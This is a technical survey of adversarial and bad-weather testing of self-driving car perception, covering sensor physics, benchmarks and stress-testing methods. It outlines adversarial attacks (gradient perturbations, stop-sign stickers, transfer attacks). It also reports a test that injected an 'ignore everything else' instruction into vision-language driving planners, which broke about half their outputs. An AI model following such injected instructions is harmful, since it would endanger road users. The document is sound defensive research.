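# Adversarial and bad-weather testing of self-driving car perception

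## How a self-driving car sees, and how weather and attackers interfere

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The computer gets current information about the road from three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record light. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and produces a point cloud, which is a set of 3D points marking where the pulses hit something. A perception model, trained on recorded road scenes, uses these data to identify objects, estimate distances and find drivable space.

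Fog, rain, snow, glare and dust degrade sensor data before it reaches the model. An attacker can also corrupt the data on purpose, for instance by putting a printed pattern on a road sign or aiming a laser at the sensor. Adversarial and bad-weather testing is the search for inputs of either kind that make perception fail.

### From sensor to steering

Most driving systems work in stages, which *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin, 2026) lists in their usual order. Perception finds the objects, lane markings and free space around the car, while localisation works out where the car is. Prediction forecasts how other road users will move. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control converts them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

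Each stage takes its input from the one before, so an error in the first stage can affect braking even when every later stage works as designed. Iqbal and colleagues trace a case in which the camera has shifted by one degree relative to the LiDAR, which produces a sideways error of 1.75 m at a distance of 100 m. The system therefore matches a pedestrian in the camera image with the wrong laser points, the tracking software reports the pedestrian's position with too much confidence, the forecast of the pedestrian's movement is too narrow, and the planner accepts a gap that is too small. Laser light reflected by fog can start the same sequence.

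*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, with multiple-choice questions about real recordings made in fog, rain, sleet and snow. Many of the models chose a cautious action when the view was poor, but they were much worse at identifying where the danger lay and which path was safe.

How much such errors matter depends on whether a person is ready to correct them. *Object Detection in Adverse Weather for Autonomous Driving* summarises the usual scale, which has six levels of automation based on how much a human takes part. At the lower levels, which count as driver assistance, the car may steer and brake, but a person must watch the road throughout and correct mistakes at once. At level 3, the person may look away but must take over on request. From level 4 upwards, the car can run without a driver or any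 human fallback within its stated conditions.

A driver using assistance features can still watch the road in fog, though the fog also limits their view. A driverless car has to detect for itself when its sensing has become unreliable, which engineers call degradation detection. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a camera whose range falls from 100 m to 20 m in heavy rain. If the car doesn't detect the loss, it will treat the road beyond 20 m as empty.

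The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of roads, speeds, weather and light in which a driving system is designed to work. A robotaxi's ODD might cover mapped city streets up to 60 km/h, by day and night, in rain up to 10 mm per hour. Such a rain limit is hard to apply because rainfall is hard to measure accurately. Smith and colleagues, from Britain's National Physical Laboratory and Met Office, spread five rain-measuring instruments over an outdoor test site with targets up to 250 m away. In a heavy shower, the one-minute rainfall rate was still uncertain by up to about 20 mm per hour. A car in traffic will have far coarser weather data. They concluded that weather data alone cannot determine when a sensor becomes unreliable, and that the vehicle must also assess how well its sensors are working.

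### How researchers score perception

Most of the test results come from two tasks, detection and segmentation. In detection, the model draws a box around each object and labels it with a class, such as "cyclist". In segmentation, it assigns a class, such as "road" or "pavement", to every pixel or laser point.

Detection recall is the share of real objects that a model finds. If ten pedestrians are in view and the model finds eight, its detection recall is 0.8. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are real. If the model marks twelve pedestrians and eight are real, its precision is 0.67. For both measures, a detection counts as correct when the intersection over union (IoU) of the model's box and the true box reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

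A detector assigns a confidence to each box, and a stricter cut-off raises precision but misses more objects. Average precision summarizes this trade-off in one number. The evaluator lowers the cut-off step by step, plots precision against detection recall, and takes the area under the curve. The mean over all classes is mAP, so a model that detects only cars and pedestrians, with average precisions of 0.9 and 0.5, has an mAP of 0.7. Studies often use different thresholds for how much a predicted box must overlap the true one. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which requires tighter boxes and gives lower numbers than mAP at 0.5 alone.

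The usual score for segmentation is mIoU, the same overlap ratio counted in pixels and averaged over classes. If the model and the correct answer each mark 100 pixels as road, and 80 pixels are in both sets, the IoU for road is 80 divided by 120, or 0.67.

These scores can obscure whether a model is missing vehicles or detecting ones that aren't there. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) tested a detector trained on clear images on simulated scenes with and without fog. In the densest fog, recall fell from 0.623 to 0.253, while precision fell only from 0.808 to 0.689. The fog caused far more missed vehicles than false detections. A missed vehicle can lead to a collision and a false detection to needless braking, but mAP combines both errors into one figure. It also gives a car 80 m away the same weight as one directly ahead.

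### Fog, and two laws of fading light

Fog is the condition for which the physics is simplest. Its droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into that path. Koschmieder's law gives the resulting brightness I of a pixel:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

J is the brightness the pixel would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance to the object. The extinction coefficient β is the rate per metre at which the fog removes light. As d grows, t shrinks towards zero and the object takes on the colour of the fog. The brightness difference between an object and the fog behind it is multiplied by t, so contrast falls as e^(−βd).

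Visibility, or meteorological optical range, is the distance V at which the contrast of a dark object falls to 5 percent. Setting e^(−βV) equal to 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/β, or roughly 3/β. Smith and colleagues quote the World Meteorological Organization's equivalent definition, the length of air that reduces a beam of lamplight to 5 percent of its original strength.

For LiDAR the corresponding rule is the Beer–Lambert law, under which a beam loses a fixed fraction of its remaining strength with every metre. A LiDAR pulse has to cross the fog twice, out and back. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give the full equation for the returning power P, which reduces, for a given sensor and uniform fog, to

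P ∝ (ρ / R²) · e^(−2αR)

Here R is the distance to the target, ρ its reflectivity, and α the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength. The exponent contains a 2 because the light travels to the target and back. The R² in the denominator accounts for reflected light spreading out, which reduces the amount that reaches the receiver from farther away, whatever the weather.

In fog with a visibility of 50 m, the extinction coefficient is ln(20)/50, or about 0.06 per metre. An object 30 m away keeps e^(−1.8) of its contrast, about 17 percent, while the laser pulse keeps e^(−3.6) of its strength, about 3 percent, before any other loss. The same calculation at other distances gives the following.

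| Distance | Contrast left for a camera | LiDAR pulse strength left after both crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% |
| 30 m | 17% | 3% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

The example uses one coefficient for both sensors, an approximation that is more accurate in thick fog than in light haze. Visibility refers to green light at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, as *Adaptive inversion algorithm for 1.5 um visibility lidar* (2017) notes, while automotive LiDARs mostly work in the near infrared, at around 905 nanometres. Light haze weakens the two wavelengths at different rates, but the rates become similar in thick fog. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter, 2019) cites laboratory measurements in which attenuation hardly depended on wavelength between 600 and 1,500 nanometres once visibility was below 500 m.

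Whether 3 percent of a pulse is enough to measure distance depends on what the pulse hits. Li and colleagues placed targets up to 27 m away in a fog chamber at Clermont-Ferrand in France, filled it with dense fog, and recorded the visibility at which each laser beam began to return the true distance. Traffic signs, whose coating reflects light straight back to its source, were fully detected at 15 m when visibility was only 15 m. At the same distance, a point on a black board of 5 percent reflectivity was detected only when visibility reached 77 m. A model fitted to the measurements estimated that the darkest surfaces at 25 m would require about 135 m of visibility. The lasers detected a car's number plate before its tyres and windows. The lower half of a pedestrian dummy was about as dark as the black board, so it was among the last things detected.

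In thicker fog, the laser aimed at the black board measured distances well short of the true 15 m. When the echo from nearby droplets is stronger than the echo from the target, the sensor records a point in mid-air. Bijelic and colleagues found a cloud of such points around all four LiDARs they tested in the same chamber. With visibility below 40 m, none could detect a board that reflected 90 percent of the light at distances close to 25 m. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 25 m only if it is travelling at about 42 km/h or less. More laser power increased the range somewhat, but eye-safety rules limit the power, and a stricter noise filter removed real points along with the false ones.

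Estimates of LiDAR range in fog with 50 m visibility vary. The 2026 review *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites measurements with no points beyond 20 m, while the simulated LiDAR of Panwar and colleagues returns almost nothing beyond 36 m. *Perception Simplex* (2022), which proposes a safety layer for obstacle detection, uses the rule that dense fog cuts range a hundredfold, so a 200 m sensor would reach 2 m. The rule assumes a LiDAR can tolerate no more attenuation in fog than it encounters at its maximum range in clear air. But range in clear air is limited mainly by the R² term, the weakening of the signal with the square of distance, and the chamber results suggest that the rule overstates the loss about tenfold.

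### Rain, snow, glare, dust and dirt

No equally simple law describes how rain affects cameras. Falling drops scatter and refract light on its way to the lens, which blurs edges and dims patches of the background, and heavy snow hides outlines altogether, according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of the same sensors at railway crossings. Drops on the glass can degrade the image more than falling rain does. Smith and colleagues recorded two spells of rain on one October day, the first peaking at 112 mm per hour and the second never exceeding 7 mm per hour. The camera image was at times less sharp during the second spell, because drops had settled on the window of the camera's housing.

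Glare occurs when a scene exceeds the range of brightness that a camera can record. Iqbal and colleagues say that an automotive camera needs a range of 120 decibels or more, a ratio of a million to one between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene. A low sun beside a shadowed road can exceed that range, and the pixels around the sun then turn uniformly white and carry no information. At night in fog, halos appear around street lamps, and light scattered back towards the lens makes the image look pale and hazy. Sunlight can also disturb a LiDAR when the sun is close to the target in its field of view, though a LiDAR otherwise works as well in darkness as by day.

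Rain weakens a LiDAR's pulse and makes objects reflect less of it. The *Multimodal Sensor Fusion* review cites controlled experiments in which rain of 45 mm per hour shortened the distance at which a LiDAR could recognise objects by about 30 percent and removed 45 percent of the valid points. Part of the loss comes from wet surfaces. Li and colleagues explain that a thin film of water makes a surface reflect less light back, which is why wet asphalt looks dark. Snowflakes and airborne dust also return echoes. Bijelic and colleagues cite field recordings in which a LiDAR detected a dust cloud as an object and missed the obstacles behind it.

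Dirt, mud, ice and condensation can stay on a sensor after the weather that caused them has passed. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, catalogue these contaminants for all three sensors, including the radar, whose plastic cover weakens the signal when it is wet or dirty. They distinguish component faults, such as a cracked lens, from failures caused by the limits of the design, as when a camera works as built but fails in fog. The causes can be hard to tell apart in the image. Becker and colleagues point out that poor focus, motion during the exposure and smoothing by the camera's software all look like blur, and that a detector that copes with one kind may still fail on another.

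### Why radar suffers least, and what it leaves out

Radar follows the same exponential law as LiDAR, but its coefficient is far smaller in fog because droplets much smaller than the radar's wavelength barely scatter it. Automotive radar at 77 gigahertz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while Panwar and colleagues note that fog droplets measure between 1 and 40 thousandths of a millimetre. The near-infrared light of a LiDAR scatters strongly because its wavelength is close to the size of the droplets. Dust and smoke also have little effect on radar, according to *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions* (2024).

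Raindrops, however, can weaken radar echoes because they are millimetres across. Smith and colleagues describe an October day when rain of more than 100 mm per hour, mixed with some hail, cut the echo from a target 175 m away by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its power, and almost hid the target. Their fitted line gives a loss of about 0.16 decibels for each extra millimetre per hour, so ordinary rain of 5 mm per hour would weaken the echo by less than one decibel. Fog also weakened the echoes over several hours, although in theory droplets in the air should have little effect. The researchers attribute this decline to water collecting on the targets and the radar.

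Radar's long wavelength gives it a coarse picture. Its angular resolution can be 100 times lower than that of cameras and LiDAR horizontally and 2,000 times lower vertically, according to *3D Object Reconstruction with mmWave Radars* (2025). Two people standing close together may merge into one echo. Radio waves also bounce off walls and other vehicles before they return, and *Radar and Camera Fusion for Object Detection and Tracking* (2024) lists these indirect paths among the sources of false alarms. Metal gives a strong echo, while wood is almost transparent to radar, according to *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems.

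*RADE-Net* (2026) tests a radar-only detector on real recordings. Models that use LiDAR score higher in normal weather but lose much of their accuracy in fog, rain, sleet and snow, where the radar model outperforms them in almost every category. The radar model remains weak on pedestrians and bicycles, which reflect little radar energy and were rare in the training data. All the radar models scored higher in bad weather than in good. Fog cannot improve a radar echo, so the bad-weather recordings probably contained easier scenes, a problem that affects any comparison between different drives.

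### Adversarial examples, and two senses of "adversarial"

Weather degrades a sensor's data without regard to the model that will read them. An adversarial example is a change chosen with the model in view. Let f be a perception model, x an input such as a camera image, y the correct answer, and L a loss function, a number that grows as the model's output departs from y. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

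maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The condition on the right keeps the change small. Under the most common measure of size, ε is the most any single pixel may change, for example 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, which a person would hardly notice. An attacker who has a copy of the model can compute how the loss responds to each pixel, change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and repeat. Because these small changes all raise the loss, thousands of them together can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, while random noise of the same size usually has no effect.

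An attacker on the road can seldom edit the image's pixels directly. A sticker on a stop sign can change its own patch of the image as much as the printer allows, but it cannot change the rest, and it has to work from many distances and angles as the car approaches. Physical limits on area, colour or laser power therefore replace the bound ε, and the attacker maximises the average loss over the views the car is likely to have. An attacker without a copy of the car's model can design the sticker using another model and hope it also works on the car's, which researchers call a transfer attack.

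The same mathematics also applies when there is no attacker. A list of natural conditions w, such as fog density, rainfall rate and the height of the sun, replaces δ, and g(x, w) is the scene x as it would look under those conditions. The tester then maximises L(f(g(x, w)), y) over all w within a permitted range. Many researchers call this adversarial testing as well, so "adversarial" can refer to either a malicious attack on the car or a search for the worst natural conditions.

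The importance of a failure under attack depends on what the attacker must know, own and be able to reach, because a cheap and reliable method may spread even if it has rarely been used so far. A failure in natural conditions matters more the more often those conditions occur. A search that can vary everything may settle on a combination that never happens, such as dense fog with hard-edged shadows, so the tester must restrict w to rule such cases out. But too tight a restriction can exclude real conditions, such as fog under a bright sky. Smith and colleagues expect this combination to be harder on cameras than fog alone, yet a test plan that varied fog and sunlight one at a time would never include it.

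## Benchmarks that add artificial fog, rain and snow

A corruption benchmark uses software to add fog, rain or snow to a recording, so that the model processes the same street with and without it. Recordings from different drives differ in their scenes as well as their weather, which makes the effect of the weather harder to isolate.

### How to build a corruption benchmark

The builder of such a benchmark starts with clear images in which people have already labelled the vehicles, pedestrians and signs. Software then degrades each image with one corruption, such as fog, at several severity levels. The objects stay in the same place, so the original labels still apply and nobody has to label bad-weather recordings by hand. The tester runs the model on the clear images and on each degraded set, then compares the scores. Becker and colleagues applied 59 degradations, from fog to faulty camera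 memory, at five levels each to the same 5,000 photographs, which produced almost 1.5 million test images.

Testers commonly average the scores over the severity levels. Suppose a detector has an mAP of 0.50 on clear images and 0.46, 0.42, 0.36, 0.28 and 0.18 at five levels of fog. Its average in fog is 0.34, or 68 percent of its score on clear images. A detector that scored 0.34 at every level would have the same average, but its score in the thickest fog would be nearly twice as high.

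Reusing the labels can cause errors. Becker and colleagues warn that a corruption that warps the image moves objects away from their marked boxes, so a correct detection can count as a miss. Dense artificial fog can also hide a car completely while its label remains, so the model loses points for missing an object that no camera could show. Although this penalty fairly reflects the danger on the road, it makes the score a poor measure of the model.

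### From photographs to driving decisions

The method dates from 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a set of degraded photographs for testing image classifiers. ImageNet-C set the convention of five severity levels for each type of corruption. That year, Michaelis and colleagues applied the method to object detection, with winter driving as their main example. The toolkit that grew out of this work has 19 corruptions, including fog, frost, snow, camera noise, blur and image compression, but not falling rain.

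Later benchmarks added more sensors and harder tasks. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) traces this development through two benchmarks from 2023, RoboBEV for camera images and Robo3D for LiDAR point clouds. DriveBench (2025) asked vision-language models about artificially degraded road scenes, and *RoboDriveVLM* tested the paths that such models plan for the car. The 2026 studies differ more from the original design. One makes the weather more severe until the detector fails, another simulates the approach to a stop sign, and ObsDriveBench, by Yan and colleagues, uses real recordings instead of artificial weather.

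### Image filters and physical models

The simplest way to add weather is with an image filter, which changes pixels without accounting for distance. Liao and colleagues, for example, simulated fog with a fog effect and a grey mask of 10, 30 or 50 percent. A uniform mask removes the same share of contrast from every object, whereas real fog removes more from distant ones. By Koschmieder's law, in fog with a visibility of 100 m, a car 10 m away keeps 74 percent of its contrast and a car 80 m away keeps 9 percent. A 50 percent mask leaves both cars with half their contrast, which makes the near car harder to detect than it would be in fog and the far car much easier.

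Physically based rendering applies Koschmieder's law to each pixel, using the distance to whatever that pixel shows. The builder sets the severity as a visibility in metres. A simulator provides exact distances, but for a real photograph they have to come from LiDAR or from a model that estimates them, and any error puts the wrong amount of haze on an object. The basic law assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and evenly lit, so it leaves out fog banks and the halos around headlamps at night. With either method, the lens has no drops on it, the road is dry, and other drivers behave as they did in good weather, unless the builder adds these effects of bad weather separately.

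For LiDAR, a physical simulator calculates how much the weather would weaken each echo, deletes the points whose echoes would be too weak to detect, and adds false points where droplets would reflect the laser. Liao and colleagues used such simulators for the point clouds in their benchmark, alongside the filtered camera images. They set the LiDAR fog to 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06 and describe these values as meteorological optical range. The values make more sense as extinction coefficients per metre, because they rise with severity, while visibility falls as fog thickens. As coefficients, they would mean visibilities of about 600, 150 and 50 m. The grey masks on the camera images correspond to no particular visibility, so the camera and LiDAR data for one test scene may simulate different densities of fog.

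### The strength at which a detector first fails

Fixed levels show how much accuracy a model loses at each level, but they can miss the point at which it starts to fail. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, searched for that point directly. They start with a clear image x and the detector's output for it, M(x), which consists of a class and a box. An operator φ then adds one condition at strength i, from 0 for no change to 1 for the most the software can apply. They raise i in steps of 0.025 until the detector gives a different class or its box no longer overlaps the original box by a set amount. The strength at that moment is the first failure coefficient (FFC), and its mean over all n images is the average first failure coefficient (AFFC):

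FFC(x) = the smallest i for which M(φ(x, i)) differs from M(x)

AFFC = [FFC(x₁) + … + FFC(xₙ)] / n

For example, suppose fog is gradually increased in three images, and a detector first misses the car at strength 0.30 in image A, 0.70 in image B and 0.95 in image C. Its AFFC is the average of these strengths, 1.95 / 3 = 0.65, but it would miss the car in image A at that strength.

Pettersen and Zhu used 100 images, 60 from dashboard cameras and 40 from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Seven operators added fog, rain, snow, shadow, sun flare, extra brightness and darkness. They tested Faster R-CNN, two versions of YOLO, and a model from the Detectron2 software library. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, while YOLO is a family of fast detectors that do both in one pass. The four detectors' AFFC scores were as follows, where a higher score means the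 detector withstood more.

| Condition | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s | Detectron2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0.590 | 0.542 |
| Rain | 0.621 | 0.402 | 0.394 | 0.404 |
| Snow | 0.365 | 0.151 | 0.193 | 0.125 |
| Shadow | 0.512 | 0.195 | 0.202 | 0.104 |
| Sun flare | 0.844 | 0.527 | 0.504 | 0.545 |
| Extra brightness | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.165 |
| Darkness | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
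| Average | 0.719 | 0.435 | 0.430 | 0.396 |

Faster R-CNN withstood the most in every condition. The newer YOLO was barely better than the older one overall, and it was worse in snow and shadow. The averages at the bottom of the table combine very different results. Faster R-CNN's average of 0.719, for example, includes a perfect score for brightness and 0.365 for snow.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN becomes dangerous above a fog strength of 0.70, the average point at which it failed. That limit is too lenient, because the detector fails on many images in weaker fog. The standard deviation across images was 0.184, so if the failure points followed a bell curve, it would fail on half the images before 0.70 and on about one in six before 0.52. Pettersen and Zhu say that a safe limit may have to account for the standard deviation, which was larger for Detectron2 in sun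 flare, at 0.367 around an average of 0.545.

The score also measures consistency rather than correctness, because it compares the detector's output with its own output on the clear image. A mistake that stays the same in fog therefore counts as robust. The score covers only the object that the detector recognises best in each image. Pettersen and Zhu acknowledge that this may have distorted the results, and they show a case where Faster R-CNN drew several boxes around a single car.

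Some of the failures probably come from the software operators that draw the weather. The detectors' confidence declined smoothly in fog but dropped suddenly in rain at strengths of about 0.4 and 0.6. In snow it fell at the first step and then partly recovered. All four detectors showed these jumps at the same strengths, so Pettersen and Zhu attributed them to the operators. The low snow scores may therefore reflect the abrupt first step more than any weakness in detecting objects in snow. Darkness had little effect until the image was almost black, which a car with working headlights would not encounter. Training on images altered by the same operators raised the average score, but additional rounds of training did not raise it further.

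### Recognising a stop sign in time to brake

A detector that fails in fog on a car 100 m away may still find it early enough to stop. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, built this consideration into their test. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculated the distance a car needs to stop at a stop sign:

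stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the result is just under 26 m. The limit used is 25.55 m.

Five detectors, all trained on COCO, processed each camera frame, and each gave a probability that a stop sign was present. Values below 0.20 counted as zero. Passing required the mean of the five values to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, and to stay at or above 0.75 after that. Vassilev and colleagues used the standard deviation of the five values as a measure of sensitivity, reasoning that the detectors' outputs differ more when conditions are difficult. For example, if three detectors give 0.9 and two give zero, the mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is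 0.44.

Most of the tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator. The first 972 scenes combined three settings each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, from a fully visible sign to a badly obscured one. Another 1,056 scenes extended the weather settings to the simulator's limits and added trees, bushes, graffiti and altered signs. A large share of the scenes passed. Fog density and sun height were the weather settings with the greatest effect. One detector, YOLOv8, was least consistent in thick fog at night. Vassilev and colleagues describe eight failures in detail.

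| Simulated scene | Mean probability at 25.55 m | Distance at which the mean passed 0.75 and stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance partly hiding the sign, clear day | about 0 | about 13.5 m |
| Same ambulance, rain at night | near 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Same ambulance, rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Same ambulance, rain and fog at night | near 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree partly hiding the sign, heaviest rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | about 8 m |
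| Altered sign, clear weather, high sun | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, sun glare | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In these cases, obstruction by the ambulance alone delayed recognition until the car was about 12 m past the last point where it could have stopped in time. Rain, darkness and fog added at most about 2.5 m more.

The altered signs had a different contrast, texture and colour. In clear weather under a high sun, the mean probability for such a sign was about 0.65 at 35 to 44 m, fell to 0.15 at 32 m, rose to 0.70 at 23 m and dropped to 0.42 at 17 m. A planner that received this signal might start braking and then release the brakes. Glare made little difference at the stopping distance, but the glare scene is hard to interpret because it places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon, a setting that represents night elsewhere in the study.

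Disagreement between the detectors did not reveal every failure. At 32 m from the altered sign, the five detectors agreed closely because nearly all of them had stopped detecting it, so a low standard deviation is reassuring only when the mean is high.

The limit of 25.55 m is also too short for rain. Vassilev and colleagues applied it to every scene, although it assumes a dry road. Their formula gives 50.7 m for wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25, so a car that recognised a sign at 30 m in heavy rain would pass the test but could not stop in time. CARLA's weather effects are also simplified, and its camera images stay sharp at speeds that would blur images from a real camera.

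Vassilev and colleagues compared the simulated results with two drives in which a person drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden by someone standing in front of it. At 25 miles per hour, the detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance of about 19 m, and the mean reached 0.75 only at about 13 m. At 10 miles per hour, they recognised the sign from 28 m away, but the mean fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m before it recovered. The drives support the simulated findings on obstruction. They don't test the findings on weather, since the paper reports no fog or rain on either drive.

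### Vision-language models that plan the drive

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model to plan a path directly from sensor data. Liao and colleagues tested seven systems, five of them built on such models, on 5,689 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Each system predicted the car's path over the next three seconds, and the error is the average distance between that path and the one the car actually took. The test was open-loop, meaning the predictions did not steer the car. The table gives the errors in metres for their own system, RoboDriveVLM, at three severities.

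| Condition | Camera, LiDAR and radar: easy / medium / hard | Camera only: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Fog | 0.39 / 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.56 / 0.75 |
| Snow | 0.40 / 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.47 / 0.48 / 0.51 |
| Rain | 0.41 / 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.53 / 0.52 |
| Darkness | 0.39 / 0.40 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.56 / 0.89 |

In artificial fog, the camera-only error averaged about 0.19 m more than in clear conditions, while with all sensors the increase was only about 0.02 m. Part of that advantage may come from the test itself, since Liao and colleagues degraded the images and the point clouds but left the radar data as recorded. In darkness, the system with all sensors was unaffected at two of the three levels but failed badly at the third, where the share of predicted paths that would have ended in a collision rose from 0.14 to 0.46 percent. The average error over the three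 levels, 0.57 m, understates that failure. Darkness does not impair LiDAR, so the LiDAR data in that test were intact, and the system evidently still depended heavily on its cameras.

Liao and colleagues also express each result as a percentage of the same system's clear-weather result, which can mislead. In fog, UniAD, which has no language model, and OpenEMMA, which has one, had nearly the same collision rates, 0.56 and 0.57 percent. But UniAD's relative score was 431 percent and OpenEMMA's about 100 percent, because their clear-weather rates were 0.13 and 0.58 percent. The study's worst relative score, 908 percent for UniAD, came from motion blur, although the paper's text attributes it to extreme weather. The worst relative score for weather was 531 percent, for UniAD in snow.

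Five other corruptions altered the text instructions given to the language-based systems. Deleting words from the instructions raised RoboDriveVLM's error from 0.39 to 1.35 m, more than any weather corruption did. Inserting a command to ignore everything else and answer with a nonsense word left 2,916 of the 5,689 frames without a valid path. The average error was still 0.40 m because it covers only the valid answers. To correct for this, Liao and colleagues multiply the relative error by one plus the share of invalid answers, which brings it to 151 percent.

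ObsDriveBench uses real weather, so it has no severity scale. Its test set has more than 13,000 questions about roughly 1,300 frames from K-Radar, a collection of drives recorded with camera, LiDAR and radar. The percentages of correct answers measure the gap between caution and understanding.

| Model | Choosing a cautious action | Identifying the risk | Judging whether a path is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
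| GPT-5 | 92 | 53 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68 | 72 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 60 | 79 |
| ReCogDrive (built for driving) | 96 | 52 | 66 |

If caution is nearly always the right answer, a model can score well in the left-hand column without recognising anything in the scene. The models scored even lower on rating how well a given sensor could observe an object, where GPT-5 got 44 percent and Gemini 54 percent. Gemini and Qwen3-VL-32B helped write the questions and answers, which may have favoured them, although human annotators checked every item.

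On that sensor-rating task, seven of the eleven existing models with separate results for each kind of weather scored higher in at least one kind of bad weather than in normal conditions. GPT-5, for instance, answered 40 percent correctly in normal weather and 54 percent in sleet. These figures do not support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that most models did best in normal weather. As with the radar scores in *RADE-Net*, the bad-weather recordings were probably easier, a problem that artificial weather avoids.

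Yan and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller model, on DriveBench, where the scenes do match. On questions about what is in the scene, it scored 42.8 percent on clear images, 41.9 with artificial snow, 41.5 with fog, 40.1 with rain and 36.2 in darkness. The losses are small, but the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly even on clear images, so its score had little room to fall. Testing whether such losses predict those in real fog or rain requires recordings made in those conditions.

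### Why severity levels do not match

A fog level of 3, a fog strength of 0.70 and a fog density of 67 percent are settings from three different programs, and none of them specifies a visibility. Even two scales that both run from 1 to 5 can differ widely. Becker and colleagues measured how much each level changes an image using LPIPS, a trained network's estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, where zero means they look identical. Their results for fog in two common toolkits follow.

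| Fog level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C toolkit | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Camera-fault toolkit | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Level 3 in the camera-fault toolkit changes the image more than level 5 in the ImageNet-C toolkit. A detector that loses 20 percent of its accuracy at level 3 of the camera-fault toolkit may therefore be more robust than one that loses 10 percent at level 3 of ImageNet-C.

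The levels within a toolkit can also be uneven. Measured pixel by pixel, levels 2 and 3 of ImageNet-C's snow are almost equally strong, and level 4 of its frost is milder than level 3. The order of the levels can depend on the measure. The camera-fault toolkit's fog is slightly milder at level 5 than at level 3 by the same pixel measure, but much stronger by LPIPS.

Becker and colleagues recommend publishing the measured strength alongside each level, but caution that image difference is not the same as difficulty for a detector. A physical unit would be more useful to a carmaker setting an operational design domain. Pettersen and Zhu also call for physical units, with fog strength corresponding to visibility in metres and rain strength to millimetres per hour. Without such units, a detector may hold up at all five levels only because the scale ends too early. Becker and colleagues observed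 that some detectors stay fairly stable up to the strongest standard level but decline sharply beyond it.

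## Automated searches for the conditions that cause failure

A benchmark with fixed severity levels tests only the conditions its builder chose. The first simulated stop-sign scenes, for example, used three settings for each of five weather and light conditions, so they would miss a failure that occurs only at a fog density between two settings. Ten settings per condition would narrow the gaps, but testing every combination would require 100,000 scenes, even with the sign fully visible in all of them.

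Timing is even harder to cover with a grid. A perception system combines observations over several seconds, so losing a few laser points may matter only at one moment, such as when another vehicle starts to turn. If the rain in a 20-second drive can switch between three rates every second, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) possible sequences. Even steady rain affects each LiDAR sweep differently, because the drops block different pulses.

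An automated search runs a test, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses that result to choose the next test. The same loop can be used to find weather conditions that cause failures or to optimise a sticker that attacks the perception system.

### How adaptive stress testing works

Engineers first used adaptive stress testing (AST) on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) adapted it to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. A test runs in short time steps. At each step, the search changes something in the car's surroundings or sensor data to find the most likely series of changes that ends in a failure.

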